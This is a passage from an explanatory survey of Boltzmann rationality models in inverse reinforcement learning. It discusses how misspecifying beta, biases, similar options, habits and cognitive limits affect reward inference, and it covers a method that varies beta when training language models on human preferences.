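Other mistakes are more dangerous than a wrong beta. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, or slightly wrong probabilities for the outcomes of each action, the inferred rewards can be at least 0.5 away from the true ones. They call this a very large distance. This is a worst-case result, and they note that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid it.

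Another theorem covers small errors in the observed behaviour itself. Suppose two options are worth 1 and 0.999 to one person, and 0.999 and 1 to another. At a beta of 1, the first person chooses the first option 50.025% of the time and the second does so 49.975% of the time. Their rankings are opposite, so the distance is 1, but it would take about four million choices to tell the two people apart reliably. Because their behaviour is so similar, a very small error in the model could reverse the inferred ranking.

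However, such a reversal loses only 0.001 per choice by the first person's own values. The distance used by Skalse and Abate does not reflect how small this loss is, because it rescales every reward function to the same size. Their result is more worrying for a person with a very low beta, who can choose almost evenly between options that differ greatly in value.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they start with a pessimistic theorem. When actions are continuous, they can construct, for any set of observations, a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose objective the learner gets badly wrong. This person differs from the learner's model only at the exact actions in the data. For example, someone's departure times might match the model except for an unusual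 chance of leaving at 8:13:27, the second the observer recorded. Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice, which seems right, because the person has to be tailored to the data.

Their positive theorem limits the error in the inferred reward parameters, θ:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\times D$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true objective, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one, and *D* is the average divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the model's, which is zero when they match. The constant *c* describes how sharply the log-probability of a choice curves as the objective changes. When *c* is small, quite different objectives can fit the data almost equally well. Since the left side is a squared error, the bound on the error halves only when *D* falls to a quarter of its value.

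The theorem requires *c* to be positive for both the person and the model, and beta affects how large *c* can be. For a softmax choice between two options, the curvature is $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, where *p* is the probability of choosing the better one. If the options can differ by up to 4 units, the multiplier 2/*c* is at least about 830 when beta is 0.1, 73 when it is 0.6 and 36,000 when it is 3. The guarantee is very weak at either extreme because choices are then almost random or almost perfectly predictable, whatever the options' exact values.

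Hong and colleagues also tested their theory in grid mazes and a lunar-landing game, using both simulated biases and human demonstrations. In these tests, small errors in the model of human behavior didn't lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. These results are evidence about ordinary cases, whereas the pessimistic theorems show that a bad case exists.

Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the squared distance between rewards. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing any ranking, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but produce opposite rankings. They also point out that the analysis assumes a unique best-fitting objective, which rarely exists in practice. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and give a simple navigation problem where the curvature condition fails.

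Much of the apparent disagreement about beta comes from the choice of error measure. Suppose a person has a beta of 0.5, the learner assumes 1, and two options differ by 4 units. With unlimited data, the learner infers a difference of 2. Hong and colleagues would count a squared error of 4, while Skalse and Abate would count no error, since the ranking is right. The regret that Ghosal and colleagues measure would also be zero. The appropriate measure depends on whether the learner will use the rewards only to rank options or also to weigh them against something on another scale.

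A modeller who can't estimate beta therefore does best to leave the scale of the rewards free and treat only their relative sizes as known. Fixing both beta and the scale by default is risky, because an error in either one then distorts the relative sizes of the inferred rewards.

### What imperfect choices reveal

A perfectly rational person's choices show the order of their preferences but not their strength. Such a person takes route A every day whether it is better than route B by 1 unit or by 4. A walker with a beta of 1 takes A on 73% of days if it is better by 1 unit, 88% if by 2 and 98% if by 4. If the true difference is 1 unit, the walker's choices over 30 trips are typically about 12 times as likely under a difference of 1 as under a difference of 2.

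Chan and colleagues use a two-option case like this to prove that softmax choices can reveal everything about the objective when perfect choices reveal nothing. Their proof assumes that the observer knows both beta and the exact choice probabilities. If beta is unknown but the same for both pairs, the observer can still learn how the gap between A and B compares with the gap between B and C, which perfect choices don't show.

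Other imperfections can also help an observer infer the objective. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect planning in small random environments, with 64 possible objectives and an observer who knew exactly how the planner was imperfect. With 30 observed steps, seven of the eight were more informative than perfect planning at some setting. Softmax noise was most informative at a beta of 10. The comparison somewhat favours the imperfect planners because it uses the best of many settings for each kind.

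In a driving simulation, the observer had to infer which of four weights a driver placed on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever weight they placed on speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about that weight. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they placed enough weight on speed, so their behaviour supplied half of the information needed to identify it.

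These benefits depend on modelling the imperfection correctly. When the observer instead assumed softmax with a beta of 10, inference about systematically biased people could be worse than ignoring their behaviour. The high assumed beta is probably part of the reason, since an observer who assumed a beta of zero would have kept the prior. Chan and colleagues also found that an observer who assumed the right kind of bias often did better than one who assumed softmax, even if the assumed strength of the bias was wrong.

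### Language models that expect too much of people

An AI system can overestimate people's rationality even if nobody has given it a value of beta. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. They compared the predictions with the rule of always picking the gamble with the higher average payout. People's choices correlated with this rule at 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94 but with people's choices at only 0.61.

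This resembles an assumed beta that is too high, but noise may not explain all of the difference. A person who prefers a certain $5 to a 50% chance of $11 may be consistently cautious, which is a different objective from maximising the average payout. Liu and colleagues didn't fit a beta to the predictions, so their correlations don't distinguish noise from caution.

They also gave the models 47 choices between sets of sweets or electric shocks and asked which choices were the strongest evidence that the chooser liked a particular item. For sweets, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's rankings, and both were close to those of an observer who assumes that people choose fairly rationally. People seem to expect more rationality from others than they show themselves. A language model that learns to interpret behaviour as people do may therefore also learn to infer too much about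 someone's preferences from a mistake.

All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. When reasoning step by step, the more capable models generally followed the average-payout rule more closely, with correlations ranging from 0.57 for the smallest model to 0.94 for GPT-4o. Greater capability alone didn't make the models' assumptions about people more realistic.

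## Which human errors can no single beta describe?

Suppose a walker takes route B every day, for whatever reason. B is worth 9, while A is worth 10 and C is worth 6, so the walker loses one unit a day. As with the walker who believed in the roadworks, the best-fitting beta is ln(3)/4, or about 0.27. With that beta, the model predicts A, which the walker never takes, on 48% of days, B on 36% and C on 16%. Over 30 days, it predicts about 14 trips by A, and the probability of the walker's actual record under the model is about one in 16 trillion. Another year of observing the walker would only make the estimate of 0.27 more precise.

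The fitted model does get the average value right. *A Predictive Theory of Games* uses this match to define the rationality of a single move as the beta at which softmax choices would be worth as much on average as that move. By this definition, a trip by B has a rationality of 0.27 whether the walker chose it out of habit, by mistake or after careful thought.

No other beta would do better, because at any beta of zero or above, softmax makes A at least as probable as B, and B at least as probable as C. Beta controls how widely choices scatter around the best option, but it can't represent a bias, meaning an error in a particular direction.

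When a person has both kinds of error, beta merges them. In the earlier example of departure times, leaving *x* minutes early or late lowers utility by *cx*². If someone leaves *m* minutes late on average, with a standard deviation of *s* minutes, the best-fitting beta is

$$\beta=\frac{1}{2c\,(m^2+s^2)}$$

With *c* at 0.02, a person who leaves ten minutes late on average, with a standard deviation of two minutes, gets a beta of 0.24. The model then predicts departures centred on the ideal time with a standard deviation of 10.2 minutes. It therefore predicts that this person will leave early half the time, when in fact they almost never do. Someone who is punctual on average but very erratic gets the same beta.

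*A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games* treats beta as covering imperfect knowledge, imprecise perception, cognitive limits and the surrounding context. Some of these scatter a person's choices, but others, such as a false belief about roadworks, shift those choices in the same direction every time.

### Options that are nearly the same

In 1960, a year after Luce published his choice axiom, the economist Gerard Debreu raised a problem that people now usually explain with buses. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. Softmax now gives each of the three equally good options a probability of one third, so the predicted chance of driving falls from 50% to 33%. A commuter who doesn't care about colour would still drive half the time. Changing beta has no effect,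 because beta only multiplies differences in value and the options are all worth the same.

Pitis gives a version for language models. A model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91%. We could give the different response a 50% chance by raising its value until beta times its advantage is ln(10), or about 2.3. But softmax would then give it a 91% chance when compared with only one paraphrase, where the sensible answer is 50%.

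Pitis recommends a *nested logit* model, which groups similar options and uses one coefficient, β, within each group and another, μ, between groups. The weight of a group is the exponential of μ times its soft value. If all eleven responses are worth zero, the soft value of the ten paraphrases is ln(10)/β. With both coefficients at 1, the paraphrases again get 91% of the probability. Raising β to 10 and leaving μ at 1 lowers their share to 56%, because a higher β reduces the extra weight a group gets for having many members.

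Someone has to draw up the groups, which is difficult when options shade into one another, as the possible paths of a robot arm do. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, measure similarity on a continuous scale instead. Written with beta, their rule is

$$P(a)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(a))}{\sum_b s(a,b)}$$

where *s*(*a*, *b*) is the similarity of two options, highest when their features are identical and falling towards zero as the features diverge. The denominator measures how crowded an option's neighbourhood is. For the commuter, let *s* be 1 for identical options and 0 for a car and a bus. If the two buses have a similarity of *s* to each other, the chance of driving is (1 + *s*)/(3 + *s*). This is 33% if the buses have nothing in common, 43% if their similarity is one half and 50% if they are identical.

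Bobu and colleagues tested the rule online with 77 people who chose paths around an obstacle on a grid. One group chose between a left and a right path of equal length, and 47.5% went left. The other group had the same two paths plus two more on the right, similar to the original right path. Softmax predicted that 23% of this group would go left, the new rule predicted 47.5%, and 41% did. The softmax prediction follows from the first group's choices without any estimate of beta, so a different beta would not have changed it.

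The result is evidence against softmax (p < 0.05), but the second group had only 37 people, so its data are compatible with any true share between about 25% and 56%. People also preferred one of the three paths on the right, which neither rule predicted.

Crowding also affects reward inference. Softmax gives a low probability to a demonstrated path that resembles many other good paths, so the robot learns too little from it, and too much from a path with few neighbours. In simulations by Bobu and colleagues, inferring objectives with each rule worked better when the simulated people followed that rule. The choice of rule therefore depends on how people behave, and the main evidence on that is the grid experiment.

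### Errors that persist

Once the objective and beta are fixed, softmax treats each day's choice as independent of the last. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a commuter who takes a slower route four days running. The model still predicts the fastest route on the fifth day, with the same confidence as on the first. Re-estimating beta each day would lower that confidence, but, as in the example of the walker on route B, it would never make the commuter's usual route the most probable choice.

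Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply softmax to *policies*, the rules a person might follow in every situation, instead of to actions or paths:

$$P(\pi)\propto\exp(\beta\,J(\pi))$$

Here *J*(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. This distribution, called the *Boltzmann policy distribution*, is a prior that Bayes' rule updates as the person acts.

A simplified case shows how the observer learns. Suppose the walker takes a usual route on 90% of days and each of two other routes on 5%. The observer starts with a 70% probability that the usual route is A, 25% that it is B and 5% that it is C. Before seeing any trips, the observer predicts B with a probability of 26%. This rises to 78% after one trip by B and 89% after two. The prior still favours good habits over bad ones, but in this case one trip is enough to outweigh it.

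Laidlaw and Dragan tested the full version on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, ordinary softmax predicted players' next actions no better than chance. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people in the same kitchen, although it learned only from the current player's moves in games of under three minutes.

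Laidlaw and Dragan also used each model to train an artificial partner. When paired with a simulated player that imitated humans, partners trained with the policy distribution consistently did better than those trained with ordinary softmax. Partners that could remember the player's earlier moves did no better than those that couldn't. So the better teamwork doesn't seem to come from adapting to each player's habits, though Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train.

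The policy distribution still contains a single beta, which now determines how good people's habits are but doesn't describe where those habits come from. If the walker takes B because they wrongly believe roadworks have closed A, and then reads that A is open, the model will keep predicting B until the walker has switched. Predicting the switch requires a model of what the walker believes.

### Limits on planning and memory

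A more ambitious approach is to simulate the limitation that causes the error. For example, a simulated walker might look only one street ahead. At the first junction, the left street saves 5 minutes immediately and nothing later, while the right street saves 3 minutes immediately and 8 later. The walker always goes left, and saves 6 minutes less than it would by going right. At the second junction, the left street saves 8 minutes and the right saves 2, all immediately, so the walker always goes left, which is the better choice.

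The walker chooses the better street at one junction and the worse street at the other, and at each junction the two options differ by 6 minutes in total savings. The best-fitting beta for both choices is zero, which gives each option a 50% chance. A model of someone who looks one street ahead predicts both choices with certainty.

Psychologists have found signs of limits on how far ahead people plan. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) cites an experiment in which models that stopped planning after a few steps explained people's choices better than a model that planned to the end. In another experiment, a mixture of planning depths fitted better than any single depth. The paper's model therefore combines several planners that share one objective but plan to different depths, and the mixture can change with the situation.

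In all these cases, the objective stays the same while the action values change, because an action's value depends on what the person expects to happen next. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when language models play games, the same preferences give an action different values under different assumptions about planning or the other player. An error in these assumptions can therefore look like a different preference or a lower beta.

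*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses a related problem, which is that Boltzmann rationality doesn't itself model how people learn. The paper applies softmax to the learner's current estimates of the rewards and assumes that the total error in those estimates grows no faster than some known limit. Early choices can then be consistently wrong, as long as the estimates improve.

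*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) simulates a forgetful agent in a maze. The agent has to look at an object in one room, then walk to the exit marked with the same object. At every step, each of its memories of the object has a fixed chance of disappearing, and the agent takes this into account when it plans. With perfect memory, it looks once and goes straight to the right exit. With a 40% chance of losing a memory, it looks several times before leaving, and with a 70% chance it goes back to check. If it always forgets, it guesses without looking.

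An observer who knew the maze and how forgetting works, but not the forgetting rate, could estimate the rate from the agent's movements. After 100 steps, the average error was less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could give a reminder or, for a larger penalty, suggest a move. It mostly left agents with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful ones and suggested moves to the most forgetful ones. A low beta couldn't guide this choice because it doesn't show whether a reminder would help.

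The agents in this experiment were simulated, and the observer used the same model of forgetting that generated their behaviour. Real people forget in more complicated ways, so the accuracy would probably be lower for them. The agents chose by softmax, based on what they remembered, so beta remains in the model, but it describes only the variation in their choices that forgetting doesn't explain.

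### Is it a bias or a preference?

To model a bias, one must first recognise it as a bias, which Armstrong argues is much harder than allowing for noise. Armstrong's example is *anchoring*, people's tendency to shift their judgements towards an irrelevant number. In a classic experiment, students first considered whether to buy a product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Those digits then strongly influenced how much they offered.

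Suppose people normally value a keyboard at $25, with random variation of about $5, but hearing a number moves their valuation a quarter of the way towards it. These numbers average about 50, so the offers average about $31. With 100 offers, a model with only random noise predicts an average of $25 with a standard error of 50 cents. The average offer is twelve standard errors away from that prediction, so the model fails.

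Two explanations predict the same offers. People may value the keyboard at $25 and have an anchoring bias, or they may have no bias and really want the keyboard more when their number is higher. The second sounds absurd, but it is about as simple to write down. If the errors were pure noise, the offers would scatter around the true value, and more data would help us locate it. A bias shifts the centre of the offers away from the true value, so more data makes us more confident in the wrong value.

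Armstrong and Mindermann formalise the argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues summarise it, favouring simpler explanations can't rule out even the hypothesis that people are trying to get the opposite of what they want. Negative betas raise the same problem, and the formal argument extends it to every kind of error.

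The argument is convincing if the observer has only behaviour and a preference for simple explanations, but observers usually have more than that. If we tell the walker that route A is open and the walker switches to it, a false belief probably caused the original choice. We could also ask the students whether their social security number should affect the price. Both tests assume that people's informed or considered choices reveal what they really want, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the choices themselves.

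Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different constraint, that people's errors should be the kind a mind with limited time and memory would make. This helps rule out the strangest hypotheses, since limited time or memory wouldn't make someone reliably find the worst option. It doesn't help much with the walker, because a mistaken belief about roadworks and a liking for route B are both ordinary.

### Letting beta vary

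A smaller change is to keep softmax but let beta vary by person, day or situation. This can represent someone who is careful on weekdays and careless at weekends, but not the walker who always takes B. Whatever beta is on a given day, A is at least as probable as B, and B's probability is at most 36%. Both limits still hold after averaging over many days or people.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* gets around this limit only by using beta to change the objective. It gives each place its own beta, which multiplies the reward there before the rewards along a path are added up. Suppose route A consists of two streets worth 4 and 6, and beta is 1 everywhere except on the second street, where it is 0.5. Route A then counts as 4 + 3 = 7 against B's 9, so B becomes the favourite by 7.4 to 1. The predictions would be the same if beta were 1 everywhere and the second street were worth 3.

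The paper acknowledges that the two are interchangeable when the data come from one person, so it proposes fitting several people who share an objective but make mistakes in different places. This helps if their mistakes do differ, but if beta can vary freely from place to place, a street that confuses everyone will still be indistinguishable from one that nobody likes. The planned experiments on human data didn't take place, and the only results are preliminary and come from simulated agents.

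### Lowering beta for biased judgements

Horter, Markham and colleagues, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every comparison its own beta when training a language model on human preferences. A second language model acts as judge and estimates the probability *D* that the response the person chose reflects a cognitive bias. Then

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-k\,(\theta-D))}$$

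where θ is a threshold and *k* determines how sharply beta changes around it. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and *k* was 30. Beta is then 0.95 when *D* is 0.3 and 0.05 when *D* is 0.5, so the formula works almost like a switch.

The comparisons used two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy, and CogBias has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. Each comparison paired the correct or least biased answer to a question with a biased one. No people took part in the comparisons. In the training data, the biased answer was labeled as preferred in three out of every four comparisons.

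On CogBias, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training. The table shows the results after training with different proportions of biased labels.

| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers with beta fixed at 1 | Correct answers with varying beta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When there were three biased labels for each correct one, random betas and fixed betas of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all failed as badly as a beta of 1. This is expected because a fixed beta rescales the learned rewards but leaves the biased answers in the majority. On BRU, varying beta gave 49.2% correct answers, versus about 10% for the alternatives. It also beat the untrained model by 8.3 percentage points, but that difference wasn't statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

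The method depends heavily on how well the judge recognises each bias. On BRU, the judge was GPT-5.2 Thinking, which gave the biased answer the higher bias score in 98% of pairs. On CogBias, it was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, which did so in 82% of pairs after Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct its systematic mistakes. Correct answers rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

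With a judge this good, it is unclear what the human comparisons add. Horter and colleagues compare their method with fixed and random betas, but not with the obvious alternative of training directly on the judge's verdicts. They also used questions with known answers to choose θ and *k*. Many real preferences have no answer key, so the judge has to decide whether an unusual choice reflects a bias or a taste. Horter and colleagues recognise a risk of paternalism, and respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally.

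### Does this beta describe a person?

Horter and colleagues call beta both a rationality parameter and a weight on each data point, and the second description is more accurate. The simulated people in their data choose the worse answer 75% of the time. Softmax with a beta of zero or above never gives the worse of two answers a probability above 50%, so beta would have to be negative to describe these people.

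Their beta also depends on which answer the person chose, but a model of choice needs a beta before the choice. Suppose the correct answer is worth 2 units more than the biased one. If the person chooses the correct answer, beta is close to 1 and the formula gives that choice a probability of 88%. If they choose the biased answer, beta is close to 0 and the probability is 50%. The two probabilities add up to 138%, so they can't describe anyone's behaviour.

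Horter and colleagues also tried setting beta by how likely the question was to provoke a bias, whichever answer the person gave. This version could describe a person who is less reliable on tricky questions, but on BRU it produced 9.4% correct answers, no better than a fixed beta. Lowering beta for a whole question reduces the weight of correct and biased labels alike, so the biased ones still dominate. The improvement came from the judge's assessment of each answer.

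The method is still sensible, because a beta near zero is a convenient way to give less weight to unreliable evidence. But the resulting betas shouldn't be read as measurements of how rational the people were.

### When one beta is good enough

Despite these failures, researchers have good reasons to keep using a single beta. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls Boltzmann rationality one of the simplest alternatives to assuming perfect rationality, and cites its use in explaining bets, attention to adverts and decisions in the brain. Laidlaw and Dragan criticise the model but agree that it can predict behaviour in new environments from little data when people are close to optimal. A robot can use the model to help someone reach an unknown goal after watching only part of a single task.

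Ordinary softmax is also much easier to compute than most of its rivals. Its predictions consist of one set of action probabilities for each situation. The Boltzmann policy distribution covers every policy a person might follow, so Laidlaw and Dragan had to approximate it with several neural networks. Zhu and colleagues had to compute the best behaviour in advance for every rate of forgetting they considered.

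More detailed models can also be wrong in more ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that any list of biases may leave out the one that matters, and a model with the wrong bias can lead to very confident but wrong interpretations of behaviour. A low beta at least makes the predictions vague, and in simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, fitting beta was enough to reduce the harm from some biases. Even the correction for similar options has a drawback. When Bobu and colleagues combined demonstrations from twelve people using a robot arm, ordinary softmax gave more consistent results than their own rule, although they couldn't tell which was more accurate.

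Whether one beta is enough depends on what the prediction is for. At a beta of 0.27, the model correctly predicts that the walker on route B will save 9 minutes a day on average, which is enough for someone waiting at the other end. But a friend who used the same model to meet the walker on the way would miss them every day, because the model gives route A the higher probability.
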